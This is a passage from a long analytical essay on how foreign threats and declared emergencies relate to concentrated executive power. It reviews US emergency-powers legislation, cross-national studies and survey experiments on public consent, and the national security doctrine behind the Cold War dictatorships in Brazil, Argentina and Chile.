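| Roman dictatorship | A consul, usually at the Senate's request | Six months | The rules allowed none |
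| National Emergencies Act today | The president | One year | A notice from the president |
| Ackerman's plan | The executive | A week or two, then every two months | A majority, then 60, 70 and 80 per cent |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | The president | 30 days, then every year | A resolution of both houses, signed or passed over a veto |

Emergencies now continue if Congress does nothing, but under the bill they would end unless Congress voted to renew them. The bill would constrain a president less if the president's party controlled both houses, because a simple majority could renew an emergency indefinitely. It also exempts emergencies that use only the 1977 economic powers act, probably because Congress would otherwise have to vote on dozens of sanctions programmes every year. Representative Steve Cohen, a Democrat who introduced the bill with the Republican Chip Roy, complained in his office's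 *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (2026) that an emergency from the Carter years was still in effect. The bill would leave that emergency in place because it rests on the 1977 act. The emergencies over energy, the Mexican border and the 2001 attacks would need Congress's approval at their next renewal.

An earlier version of the bill passed a House committee in September 2024, and Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* lists sponsors from both parties in both houses. Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his emergency powers, so this one would need the two-thirds majorities that Congress did not reach in 2019.

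## What statistics and experiments show about threat and power

The debate over emergency power draws mostly on the history of a few countries, above all the United States. Some researchers have instead compared dozens of countries over decades to test Lasswell's prediction that foreign danger goes with more concentrated power. Others have used surveys to find out whether frightened people accept more concentrated power. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly chooses which participants read something alarming, so the reading is the only systematic difference between the groups.

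### Threatened borders and weaker opponents

Scholars had often assumed that danger centralizes power without explaining how, and Gibler's *Outside-In* (2010) set out the steps. When another state seriously threatens a country, opposition politicians have strong reasons to support the leader, even in non-democracies. The leader uses this support to reduce the number of institutional veto players, bodies such as a second chamber or an independent court that can block a decision.

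Gibler (2012) assumed that leaders are equally ambitious in safe and threatened countries, and that in both they try to extend their power while their opponents try to stop them. In this account, a threat weakens the opponents' bargaining position, so even a leader of ordinary ambition can gain power.

Gibler thinks threats to territory do the most to centralize power. People who fear occupation care less about other issues, and a government needs a large army to hold or take ground, which is why Hamilton thought Britain was lucky to be an island. In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler used the same argument to explain why some democracies stop being democratic. They argued that latent threat, a danger to territory that exists even when nobody is fighting over it, concentrates authority in the executive, helps leaders build large land armies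 and weakens democratic institutions. Such a danger can last for generations, so it is closer than a single war to the lasting tension in Lasswell's thesis.

The main difficulty is telling whether foreign threats lead to dictatorship or dictatorships prolong the threats. Generals who govern a country have reason to keep a border dispute alive, because it justifies their budget and position. Dictatorships would then have more territorial disputes than democracies even if no dispute had ever damaged a democracy. India and Pakistan have quarrelled over Kashmir since 1947. Pakistan's army has repeatedly taken power, while India has kept elected governments, though it was under emergency rule from 1975 to 1977. India is a rare exception to Gibler's pattern and may support the view that institutions decide the outcome. But India is much larger than Pakistan and has had less reason to fear for its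 survival, so the two countries did not face the same danger.

### Foreign danger and violence by the state

In *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023) studied whether foreign threats make governments more violent towards their own people. They measured political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings by the state from 1980 to 2016 in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Because governments hide these abuses, the researchers used a score that combines several sources and allows for undercounting. The score doesn't directly measure centralized power, since a leader can gather power without hurting anyone.

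They could not observe danger directly either, so they estimated it from six signs:

- a rivalry with another state
- a position between two rivals
- a territorial claim
- high military spending by neighbours who are not allies
- a large number of borders
- a short time since another state last targeted the country in a military dispute

Artabe and colleagues' statistical model gives more weight to signs of threat that tend to occur together. Territorial claims contributed most, which fits Gibler's emphasis on land. Syria and Iraq score high and Madagascar low. When a year in which another state targeted a country is compared with a year in which none did, the first scores higher about 83% of the time. Part of this accuracy is built in, because one of the six signs is the time since the last such dispute. Even so, this is a fairer test of Lasswell than Rubinson's index of garrison states,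 because Artabe and colleagues measured the danger separately from its supposed results.

Their regression compares each country with its own average. For Syria, it measures whether the country was more repressive than usual after it had been more threatened than usual, so the result can't come merely from Syria being both threatened and repressive. The model also removes effects shared by all countries in a given year, such as those of the end of the Cold War, and allows for changes in population, national income, democracy and civil war. On average, after a country's threat score rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores are spread, abuse rose by 14 per cent of a standard deviation.

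Suppose abuse scores follow a bell curve and a government is in the middle, more abusive than 50 of every 100 governments. After a large increase in foreign danger, it would be more abusive than about 56, which is a modest shift. But the same average could also result if a few governments became much more violent and most did not change.

The 14 per cent leaves out a second path, through which threat reduces abuse. Danger pushes a state to raise more revenue, as Tilly described, and a government that depends on taxpayers and pays its police properly tends to abuse people less. Artabe and colleagues estimated the size of this path by multiplying the effect of threat on the state's capacity by the effect of capacity on abuse. In one version, which uses a broad measure of capacity, these effects are 0.110 and −0.229, so one extra unit of threat reduces abuse by about 0.025 through capacity.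 This offsets less than a tenth of the direct increase of 0.298.

Ukraine after 2014 illustrates both paths. Faced with Russia, its government introduced a war tax and reformed the civil service. In 2021 prosecutors also charged Viktor Medvedchuk, a leading pro-Russian politician, with treason. Artabe and colleagues cite the charge as an example of the political cover that a foreign threat provides. It might equally be an ordinary prosecution of an enemy's ally, and telling which would require examining the evidence in his case.

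Earlier research on war and repression found a weak or mixed relationship. Artabe and colleagues suspect this was because the two paths have opposite effects. But the effect they found for the second path is too small to mask the first, so their better measure of danger may be the likelier reason for their clearer result.

Their estimate also depends on danger coming from outside. They argue that it mostly does, because it arises from the aggressor's interests and alliances. But a government that is planning a crackdown may first start a quarrel abroad, and its treatment of a minority may provoke a neighbour where the same minority lives. Abuse and danger would then rise together even though the danger did not cause the abuse. Comparing a country with its own past does not solve this problem.

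The results give little support to the view that institutions determine the effects of threat. Artabe and colleagues found only inconclusive evidence that these effects differ between democracies and dictatorships. Among OECD countries, they found no link between threat and state capacity. The results also do not contradict Desch, who asked only whether soldiers obey civilians.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

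According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90 per cent of the world's constitutions have provisions for a state of emergency. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), put the figure at 75 per cent for the same countries and years, which gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on choices in the analysis.

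Lührmann and Rooney explained the earlier version of their study for a general audience in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democracy with scores from the V-Dem Institute, which draws on the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts, and found 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They combined this data with two sources on declared emergencies and accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

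The 75 per cent figure is a relative increase between two risks that may both be small, so it does not mean that most emergencies end in dictatorship. If, for illustration, 2 in 100 democracies without an emergency began to decline in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would make it 3.5 in 100 for those with one. Lührmann and Rooney also reported that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. To know whether the emergency made collapse more likely, one would have to compare that figure with the share of other declines that ended in collapse.

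The biggest problem is that leaders choose when to declare an emergency. A leader who already plans to take more power may declare one because it is useful, in which case democracy would have declined anyway, perhaps more slowly. Two of Lührmann and Rooney's examples raise this doubt. Hugo Chávez campaigned for the presidency of Venezuela in 1998 on a promise to replace the constitution, and the legislative emergency of 1999 helped him do it. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016, and his government went on to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut 1,500 civil groups. But the authorities had already seized *Zaman*, a leading opposition newspaper, four months before the coup attempt.

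The crisis behind an emergency, such as a coup attempt, can also harm democracy by itself. Lührmann and Rooney partly allowed for this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse. Their statistics show that emergencies and democratic decline go together, which is better evidence that emergencies are a symptom than that they worsen the decline. To test whether they worsen it, researchers would need to compare countries that faced similar crises under similar leaders, where only some of the leaders declared an emergency.

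The Covid pandemic came close to such a test, because almost every country took emergency measures against the same disease. Acting was therefore not in itself a sign of ambition, and researchers could compare how far governments went. Those that violated democratic standards did not have lower reported death rates than those that kept to them. This suggests that the violations were unnecessary, though it doesn't show whether the leaders knew that.

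In 2026, the Israel Democracy Institute published a comparison of five countries that had been stable democracies and then became much less democratic. It identified three ways in which emergencies contributed to the decline: leaders used formal emergency powers, used ordinary laws that gave them equivalent powers, or used the language of emergency to make a measure seem urgent. A researcher who counts only declared emergencies would miss the second and third. The comparison concluded that emergencies speed up democratic erosion but do not make it inevitable. Because all five countries had declined, it cannot show how often an emergency does no lasting damage.

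Many emergencies have nothing to do with a foreign enemy. Lührmann and Rooney mention the one Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo declared in the Philippines in 2001 after protests over her predecessor's arrest. Their figure therefore measures the risk of emergency rule in general. Together with Gibler's work, it suggests that foreign danger can lead to emergencies, and emergencies to democratic decline, but neither study tests the whole chain.

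### What frightened people will give up

Gibler's account and securitization theory both require somebody to go along with the leader. The attacks of 11 September 2001 let researchers study how far the American public would do so. *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), from Michigan State University, describes a telephone survey of 1,488 people that two of the university's political scientists, Darren Davis and Brian Silver, ran between November 2001 and January 2002. About 84 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, yet nearly 55 per cent were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers if this meant limiting constitutional protections. Respondents' answers varied greatly depending on the measure.

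| Measure | Answer |
|---|---|
| Investigating non-violent protesters | 92 per cent opposed |
| Racial profiling | 82 per cent opposed |
| Searching suspected terrorists without a warrant | 77 per cent opposed |
| Monitoring telephone calls and email | 66 per cent opposed |
| Detaining terrorism suspects indefinitely | 53 per cent opposed |
| A national identity card | 54 per cent in favour |
| Stopping teachers from criticizing anti-terrorism policy in class | 60 per cent in favour |
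| Making membership of a terrorist organization a crime | 71 per cent in favour |

These figures show how many rights people would defend a few months after a major attack, but not how fear changed their views, because the survey had no earlier answers for comparison. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, therefore compared more and less worried people, and found that those who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less. Each step up a four-step scale of concern about another attack went with nearly five points less support on a scale from 0 to 100, even among people with similar politics, age and education.

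Trust in the government made a large difference. The model predicted about 70 per cent support for the liberty side of the questions among people who felt no threat and never trusted the government, and just under 50 per cent among those who felt most threatened and always trusted it. African Americans were more protective of civil liberties than white Americans at every level of worry.

The link with fear weakened when the survey team interviewed people again in later years. The correlation between threat and support for liberties went from −0.24 in the first round to −0.13 in the third, where −1 is a perfect opposite relationship and 0 is none. Opinions also moved easily in either direction when interviewers gave each person a counterargument. Of the people who favoured indefinite detention, 42 per cent moved towards protecting liberties when told that innocent people might spend a long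 time in jail without charge, and 43 per cent of opponents moved towards allowing detention when told that it might prevent crimes.

In other American survey data, people who felt more threatened by terrorism supported counterterrorism policies more strongly only if they believed the policies worked. This complicates the view that public consent is a simple trade of liberty for security, because a government can win consent by exaggerating what a measure will achieve, even if it describes the danger honestly.

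Worried people may differ from calm people in ways that Davis and Silver did not measure. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues addressed this problem in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), which studied the Covid pandemic. They collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. At the start, 77 per cent of people on average said they were willing to give up some civil liberties, ranging from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China.

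To test whether worry caused this willingness, Alsan and colleagues first used the weekly death rate in each person's region, which can raise worry but does not depend on that person's character. A rise of one standard deviation in worry about health increased willingness to give up one's own rights by 10.5 percentage points, to weaken privacy by 12.9 points, and to give up a free press by 17.4 points. The researchers controlled for regional lockdowns, which also follow deaths and might change people's minds.

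They also ran an experiment with more than 13,000 people in seven countries. A random half saw photographs of overwhelmed hospitals and an explanation of how infections multiply. The extra worry this caused made people 16 points more willing to give up rights, nearly 14 points more willing to relax democratic procedures, and 22 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app. The app result matters because people often say one thing in a survey and do another. It also gives a small example of how a ratchet effect could begin, since an app can stay on a phone after its owner stops worrying.

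The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that fear changes what people accept. But findings about a virus may not apply to a foreign enemy. People may give up freedom of movement more readily when their own movement could infect others. On the other hand, emergency powers against foreign agents may be easier to accept than a lockdown, because they fall on a few people rather than almost everybody.

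Alsan and colleagues found that in every country they studied, people with less money or education were less willing to give up rights, as were Black Americans. Davis and Silver found a similar pattern by race and trust. People who have reason to expect bad treatment from officials seem less willing to give them more power, but they often have the least influence over whether the government gets it.

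Information about abuses can also reduce consent. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, in *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, ran an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Those who read about how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain Covid became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long run, but did not become more supportive of democratic procedures in general.

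### Whether a common enemy unites people

Gibler expects opponents to support a threatened leader. Myrick's *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) uses three studies to test a related idea in the United States, where some writers hoped that fear of China would bring Republicans and Democrats together.

Myrick used a computer to measure how differently the two parties spoke in Congress about countries that had caused a security crisis for the United States. There is some evidence that earlier crises narrowed the difference, but recent ones have often widened it.

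The second study used 1,457 Gallup polls, from Eisenhower's presidency to Obama's. Myrick measured how much more the president's own party approved of him than the other party did. During an international crisis, the gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 of a standard deviation. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half of this effect had disappeared, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Crises that turned violent had somewhat larger effects. But in the fullest version of the analysis, an election year widened the gap by about twice as much as a crisis narrowed it.

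In the third study, in June 2019, Myrick surveyed 2,500 American adults. A random fifth read nothing about China. The others read a summary of a real intelligence report on Chinese spying, cyberattacks and military expansion. Some versions credited the warning to nonpartisan experts, and others to the Trump administration. When experts gave the warning, the gap between the parties in how threatening they found China was about a third as large as among people who had read nothing. When it came from the Trump administration, the parties moved further apart. Neither version made people like the other party more.

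Who gives the warning may matter more at some times than at others. Researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a warning from President Joe Biden. By then the two parties largely agreed that China was a threat. Every version of the warning increased support for tougher measures, such as higher military spending, by about the same amount in both parties, whoever gave it. Again, the warnings did not reduce dislike of the other party on any of four measures.

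These results suggest that Gibler's first step, in which the opposition supports the leader, is weak in a country as divided as the United States. But a president whose party controls Congress does not need the other party's support to gain new powers, so a warning that frightens only the president's own voters may be enough.

Surveys of Americans may also be a poor test of how foreign threats affect public opinion. *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion* (Weeks, 2014) argues that such threats make people value order over freedom mainly in non-democracies, because leaders there have more room to exaggerate them. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?*, a paper on China, analyses more than 800,000 social media posts by state-affiliated outlets and finds that hostile news about foreign rivals was consistently common. It argues that this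 news makes readers afraid of liberal democracy, and therefore opposed to democratic reform, without necessarily making them like their own government more. If so, a government could benefit from foreign enemies even if no crisis ever raised its popularity.

### Protesters with foreign friends and rivals with autonomous weapons

The threat in the studies so far is a foreign enemy or a disease. Chow and Levin's *Muddying the Waters* tests what happens when a government says a foreign power is behind a protest movement at home. Real cases are hard to learn from, because foreign governments choose which movements to help and leaders choose which ones to accuse. To avoid both problems, Chow and Levin ran survey experiments in the United States and Canada and randomly assigned which respondents heard the accusation.

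Credible accusations of foreign interference reduced public support for a protest movement. Chow and Levin say this happened because the accusations discredited the movement among its sympathizers and aroused nationalist fears. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the movement was a fictional climate group, and even environmentalists turned against it when they heard that it might have foreign funding. They may have cared so much about the cause that they resented anyone who joined it for other motives. The fall in support among sympathizers matters most because a government would expect them to object if it acted against the group.

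The result applies only to "credible" accusations, so the public may still dismiss a weak one. An experiment among Iranian intellectuals suggests that the charge is more believable when protesters have asked for international help. Diplomatic support from abroad was most damaging in that case, because the request fitted the government's usual claim that the protesters were working with foreigners. In another experiment, 1,800 Americans' answers to questions about Black Lives Matter, a movement against police violence, depended heavily on which country supported the protesters.

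Early polls asked Americans about "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a person's decision, in the abstract and found that most opposed them. In a 2016 article, the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported two survey experiments that described specific circumstances. People became significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to see them used if this would protect American troops.

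Later, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka ran another survey experiment with Americans to find out why people opposed autonomous weapons. The most important worry was error: people's views depended greatly on whether they thought these weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. Worries about who would be responsible when something went wrong had no detectable effect. If this holds more widely, better accuracy could win over much of the public before anyone has settled who answers for a wrongful killing. But Horowitz's questions were about the armed forces, and willingness to build a weapon because a rival has one does not imply willingness to let the police use it.

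### Consent against foreigners and force against citizens

Statistics link foreign danger to somewhat more abuse by governments. Experiments point in the same direction, with worry making people somewhat more willing to give up rights. Rallies behind a president fade within weeks, while Gibler and Lasswell describe changes that last for decades. These findings could both be true, because where a power is easier to start than to stop, a government may need public support only at the beginning.

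Neither kind of evidence shows whether people who accept harsh measures against foreigners will also accept them against fellow citizens. Davis and Silver's survey gives a reason to doubt that they will. In it, 92 per cent of respondents opposed investigating peaceful protesters, but only 53 per cent opposed the much harsher measure of indefinitely detaining non-citizens suspected of belonging to a terrorist organization. Respondents may have been less protective of the non-citizens because they were foreign or because they were terrorism suspects, and the survey cannot separate the two reasons.

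Chow and Levin's experiments come closest to an answer, because accusing protesters of foreign backing is a way of casting citizens as foreigners. But a person who stops supporting a protest may still object to the police beating the protesters. An experiment could test this by telling a randomly chosen group that a foreign state pays for a protest, then asking everyone whether the government may ban it, hold its leaders without charge or send in soldiers. This method is feasible, since a researcher in Russia has already used a survey experiment to study how protesters' gender affects the public's tolerance of force against them.

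The scores Artabe and colleagues used cover what governments did to people under their own rule, but a death in custody raises a country's score by the same amount whether the public approved of it, objected to it or never heard about it.

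## The internal enemy in Latin America's Cold War dictatorships

Most of the officers who seized power in Brazil in 1964, in Chile in 1973 and in Argentina in 1966 and again in 1976 already believed that some of their fellow citizens were foreign enemies. Many had learned in military schools that the Cold War was a world war, that subversion at home was one of its fronts, and that an army's duty therefore included fighting people in its own country. Historians call this teaching the national security doctrine. Armies that had trained mainly to deter their neighbours, who had become no more dangerous, turned towards an internal enemy.

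### Foreign lessons and local habits

Part of the doctrine came from France. French officers who lost Indochina in 1954 concluded that their opponents had won by organizing and indoctrinating the population, a kind of conflict they called *guerre révolutionnaire*, or revolutionary war. In Algeria they tried to fight it with similar methods. In Algiers in 1957 the civil authorities gave police powers to paratroopers, who searched the city block by block, held suspects without charge and tortured many of them for names. The same year, French officers began advising at the Argentine army's war college in Buenos Aires.

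Chisholm (2018), in *Counterinsurgency, military education, and the erosion of apolitical professionalism*, traces the spread of the French theory to Brazil and argues that counterinsurgency is inherently ideological. In both France and Brazil, officers learned the theory in the schools meant to make them professionals, and it drew them into politics. French officers helped bring down their own republic in 1958, and some generals attempted a coup in 1961.

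Through the 1950s, the United States justified military aid to Latin America as defence of the hemisphere against outside attack. After Fidel Castro's revolution in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy's administration shifted the emphasis to internal security in 1961. American instructors then taught counterinsurgency to thousands of Latin American soldiers, many of them at a school in the Panama Canal Zone that the US Army renamed the School of the Americas in 1963.

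Brazil's version predates both influences. The Higher War College opened in Rio de Janeiro in 1949, with American advisers and the National War College in Washington as its model. The Brazilians changed the design by admitting businessmen, judges and civil servants alongside officers, and by teaching economic development as a part of security. The college's best-known thinker, Golbery do Couto e Silva, argued in the 1950s that nuclear weapons made open war between the great powers less likely, so the Soviet Union would advance by subverting weak countries. After the 1964 coup he founded the new government's intelligence service.

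Brazilian officers had also looked for enemies at home before the Cold War. In 1937 President Getúlio Vargas cancelled elections and made himself dictator after his government publicized the "Cohen Plan", a supposed communist scheme for revolution. An army captain, Olímpio Mourão Filho, had written it. Mourão Filho, by then a general, started the coup of 31 March 1964 by sending his troops towards Rio.

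Foreigners supplied techniques, vocabulary and confidence to officers who were already inclined to use them. The imported teaching alone cannot explain the dictatorships, because officers from Venezuela and Colombia took the same US courses and their countries kept elected governments through the 1960s and 1970s.

### From a world war to a teacher's ideas

The doctrine's reasoning is clearest in what officers said. In *Of Victims and Executioners*, Pion-Berlin and Lopez (1989) studied the speeches, press conferences and secret directives of the junta that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983. Its members assumed that a world war between communism and what they called Western civilization was already under way, and that Argentina was one of its main theatres.

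The Soviet Union had no army near Argentina, so Argentine officers concluded that the enemy must be fighting from inside the country, through guerrillas, unions, universities and newspapers. Citizens working for the enemy looked like any others, so officers identified them by their ideas. General Jorge Videla, the junta's first president, counted even unarmed people as terrorists if the ideas they spread were "contrary to Western and Christian civilization". He defined a subversive even more loosely, as "anyone who opposes the Argentine way of life".

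Once the military saw ideas as weapons, it could treat almost any public question as a military one. General Osiris Villegas, whom Pion-Berlin and Lopez call the chief ideological architect of the 1966 military government, held that all national politics should be understood in terms of national security. On this view, a judge who frees a suspect or a minister who gives in to a strike weakens the war effort.

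The officers also believed that defeated guerrillas would return to ordinary life in disguise to prepare the next phase. This made the theory almost impossible to disprove, because they could take both attacks and the absence of attacks as evidence that the war was continuing. Unlike a conventional war, it could not end in surrender, because the enemy was defined by its opinions and no one could surrender on its behalf.

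### Stepan's new professionalism

Samuel Huntington argued in the 1950s that professional training keeps soldiers out of politics, because officers who concentrate on fighting foreign armies have neither the time nor the skills to govern. But Brazil's army was highly professional by his standards, with competitive schools and promotion by merit, when it took power in 1964.

The political scientist Alfred Stepan explained this in 1973 with the idea of a "new professionalism". According to *Origins of the “New Professionalism” of the Brazilian Military*, he used Brazil and Peru to show how the idea arose and how it expanded the military's role in politics. Stepan focused on what officers were becoming expert in. An officer who prepares to defeat a revolution at home has to study land ownership, wages, schools and political parties. After some years he may well decide that he understands the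 country's problems better than the politicians do. Stepan thought that the more professional such an army became, the more likely it was to intervene.

Peru is the more surprising of his cases. Its officers studied the same kinds of problems as Brazil's, but after seizing power in 1968 they broke up the great estates and gave the land to those who worked it, while Brazil's generals repressed the movements that demanded land reform. The new professionalism can explain why officers are ready to govern, but not what they do in office.

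It fits Chile less well, because the Chilean army had stayed out of government for four decades while sending many officers to American courses. Its commander, General René Schneider, insisted in 1970 that the army would respect the election of the socialist Salvador Allende, and conspirators killed him for it. By September 1973 Chile had runaway inflation and long strikes, and the lower house had accused Allende of breaking the constitution. Without that crisis, the army might not have acted on the doctrine.

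Stepan's argument supports Desch's claim that civilian control is weakest when an army focuses on internal threats. It fits less well with Lasswell's expectation that soldiers would gain power in countries under heavy threat from abroad. Argentina also offers some support for Andreski's warning that internal work makes an army less fit for war. Alfredo Astiz of the Argentine navy infiltrated a group of mothers looking for their missing children and marked some of them for abduction. When British forces arrived at his post on South Georgia in 1982, he surrendered without a fight.

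### Turning the doctrine into law

Brazil's generals wrote the doctrine into a series of decrees. In October 1965 they gave military courts the power to try civilians for crimes against national security. Their security law of March 1967 made every person responsible for national security, which it defined to include the repression of "adverse psychological war" and of revolutionary war. The term "psychological war" was vague enough that a prosecutor could apply it to a song or a leaflet.

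In a speech to the Chamber of Deputies in September 1968, the deputy Márcio Moreira Alves urged Brazilians to boycott the Independence Day parades and suggested that young women stop going out with officers. The government asked the Chamber to lift his immunity so it could prosecute him, and on 12 December the Chamber refused. The next day the president issued Institutional Act No. 5, the regime's harshest measure. It let him close Congress, remove elected officials and suspend anyone's political rights for ten years. In cases of crimes against national security, it ended habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge can order the state to justify holding a prisoner. It also barred courts from reviewing what the government did under the act. The act had no expiry date and lasted ten years.

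Argentina's military government under General Juan Carlos Onganía issued a defence law in October 1966 that defined national security as a condition in which the nation's vital interests are safe from "substantial interferences and disturbances". The definition does not mention foreigners or weapons.

Civilians then sent the army into action. In February 1975 President Isabel Perón, who had succeeded her husband Juan Perón, ordered it to "neutralize and/or annihilate" the actions of subversive elements in the province of Tucumán, where a guerrilla group was trying to hold territory. In October Ítalo Luder, as acting president, extended the order to the whole country. The army interpreted "annihilate" for itself, and officers later cited the decrees as authority for what they did. Luder told the court that tried the junta's leaders in 1985 that the word had meant destroying the guerrillas'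 ability to fight, not acting outside the law.

On 12 September 1973, the day after the coup, Chile's junta decreed that the state of siege it had declared should count as a "state or time of war" for the purposes of military justice. Courts-martial could then try civilians under wartime rules and impose wartime penalties, including death. The Supreme Court refused to review their verdicts because it said it had no authority over military courts in wartime.

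The law of war is looser than peacetime law, but it still forbids torture and the killing of prisoners. Chile's junta claimed the powers of wartime while ignoring these prohibitions. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted that if Chile had been in a state of war, the Geneva Conventions had protected the prisoners, which gave judges a way around the amnesty the junta had granted in 1978.

### The dead and the disappeared

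After the dictatorships ended, each country set up an official commission to investigate the deaths. The last column gives each total divided by the approximate population at the time.

| Country | Commission's findings | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 8,960 disappeared (1984) | About 340 |
| Chile | About 3,200 killed or disappeared (1991 and 1996) | About 320 |
| Brazil | 434 killed or disappeared (2014) | Under 5 |

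The Argentine figure comes from an incomplete list of disappearances. Pion-Berlin and Lopez used an estimate of 15,000 killed or missing, and Argentine human rights organizations say 30,000. A later Chilean commission recognized tens of thousands of survivors of political imprisonment and torture. The Brazilian total leaves out Indigenous people. Brazil's commission estimated that at least 8,350 of them died through the state's actions or neglect between 1946 and 1988.

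Even allowing for these gaps, Brazil's government killed far fewer of its political opponents in proportion to population than the other two, although Brazilian officers had done the most in the region to develop the doctrine. The doctrine may explain why all three armies treated politics as war, but it doesn't explain why they killed at such different rates. The political scientist Anthony Pereira emphasizes the courts. Brazilian officers and judges had long worked together, so the government could prosecute its opponents, and military courts tried more than 7,000 people. Torture was common in these cases, but prosecution created an official record that made it harder to kill defendants secretly.

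Argentine officers had lost faith in trials. A special court convicted hundreds of guerrillas from 1971 onwards, but an amnesty freed them in 1973, and gunmen murdered one of the judges the following year. After 1976 the armed forces mostly abducted people and denied holding them, so judges could not order their release even though habeas corpus remained law. In March 1977 the journalist Rodolfo Walsh, a member of the Montoneros guerrilla group, wrote in his *Open Letter From a Writer to the Military Junta* that courts had refused more than seven thousand habeas corpus petitions in a year. He added that kidnappers had taken, one by one, the fifty or sixty lawyers who dared to file them. Navy men ambushed and shot him the day after he dated the letter.

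### Were victims chosen for what they did or what they thought?

Pion-Berlin and Lopez tried to work out statistically how the Argentine junta chose its victims. A human rights group gave them a list of about 5,500 disappeared people, and they could identify the occupation or union of 2,078. They counted how many members of each union disappeared each month, then tested whether the number depended on the union's size, its sector, its political influence and whether the military had taken over its leadership. They also included the previous month's disappearances, to allow for repression that continued out of habit.

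The number of disappearances in the previous month was by far the best predictor of the number in the current month. Larger unions lost more members, and teachers disappeared more often than the size of their union would predict. Political influence made no detectable difference, and neither did working in industry or for the state. In a separate analysis of individual unions, the excess was largest for teachers, at 3.4 disappearances a month, compared with 1.8 for metalworkers, whose union was about 40 per cent larger.

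Pion-Berlin and Lopez concluded that the national security doctrine justified terror in the officers' eyes, while free-market economics led the officers to target organized labour, which they blamed for inflation and an overgrown state.

The evidence for the economic part is weaker than they suggest. They counted victims rather than the share of members who became victims, so a larger union would lose more people even if the army picked names at random. They also compared manual workers' 30 per cent share of the disappeared with organized labour's 13 per cent share of the population, but the population includes children and pensioners, whom the army seldom took. The result for teachers holds up better. Teachers had little power over the economy, and the military had not taken over their union, but teachers did spread ideas, which Videla had said a terrorist might do.

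The study cannot settle whether victims had taken part in armed struggle, because the list did not record their politics. The guerrillas recruited in factories and universities, so an army hunting real guerrillas would also have taken many workers, students and teachers. Pion-Berlin and Lopez base their view that most victims had never been politically active on other evidence. For example, nearly 70 per cent of the disappeared were at home or at work when their captors came, though many guerrillas also lived at home. The officers could have settled the question by charging the people they seized, but they charged none of them.

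### The officers' defence

Argentine officers have always maintained that they were fighting a war others began, and they had a case. The Montoneros and the People's Revolutionary Army killed hundreds of people, including soldiers, police, businessmen and trade unionists, and kidnapped others for enormous ransoms. In October 1975 the Montoneros attacked an army regiment in Formosa province. Cuba had trained guerrillas from many Latin American countries, including Argentina, and in 1966 it hosted a conference in Havana to promote armed revolution on three continents.

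The timing of the repression is harder to defend. Pion-Berlin and Lopez write that the Argentine army had beaten the guerrillas by the end of 1975, leaving them able to carry out only sporadic attacks by early 1976. The junta took power that March, and disappearances then rose sharply. The risk that the guerrillas would recover might have justified watching them closely, but it does not explain more than 300 secret detention centres.

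Brazil's main guerrilla campaigns began after the 1964 coup, and the groups grew after Institutional Act No. 5 closed most peaceful routes for opposition. Before the coup there had been land occupations, mutinies by sailors and sergeants, and a small number of peasant activists with Cuban training. In Chile the junta announced that it had found "Plan Z", a left-wing plot to murder officers and their families, but never produced credible evidence for it. Chile did have a small armed group with Cuban help, but the army controlled the country within days of the coup, and much of the killing came later. In October 1973 an army party flew from town to town by helicopter and had more than seventy prisoners shot, including some who had turned themselves in when summoned.

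The best comparison is Venezuela, where Cuba's involvement was at least as direct. In 1963 the government found a cache of Cuban weapons on a beach, and in 1967 its troops captured Cubans who had landed with guerrillas. Venezuela's soldiers fought a hard campaign and committed serious abuses, but they served under elected presidents, who eventually offered the guerrillas an amnesty. A real guerrilla threat backed by Cuba evidently did not force an army to take over the state.

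The juntas' dealings with other governments are also hard to reconcile with their claim to be fighting a world war against communism. When the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, Argentina's generals sold the Soviets more grain, and Soviet diplomats helped shield them from criticism at the United Nations.

Argentina and Chile nearly went to war in 1978 over islands in the Beagle Channel. Yet since late 1975 their armies had been cooperating in Operation Condor, a secret system through which they and the governments of Uruguay, Paraguay and Bolivia, later joined by Brazil, tracked each other's exiles. Argentine agents helped Uruguayan officers seize and torture Uruguayans in Buenos Aires. In September 1976, agents of Chile's secret police killed the former minister Orlando Letelier with a car bomb in Washington.

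### Brazil's law outlives the generals

When civilians returned to power in Brazil in 1985, they kept a national security law that the military government had revised in 1983. The 1988 constitution also let the armed forces act to guarantee "law and order" at the request of the civil powers. In 2018, the army took charge of all the police forces in the state of Rio de Janeiro to fight organized crime. The Higher War College, which uses the name Brazilian War College in English, also remained open and marked its 75th anniversary with a special publication.

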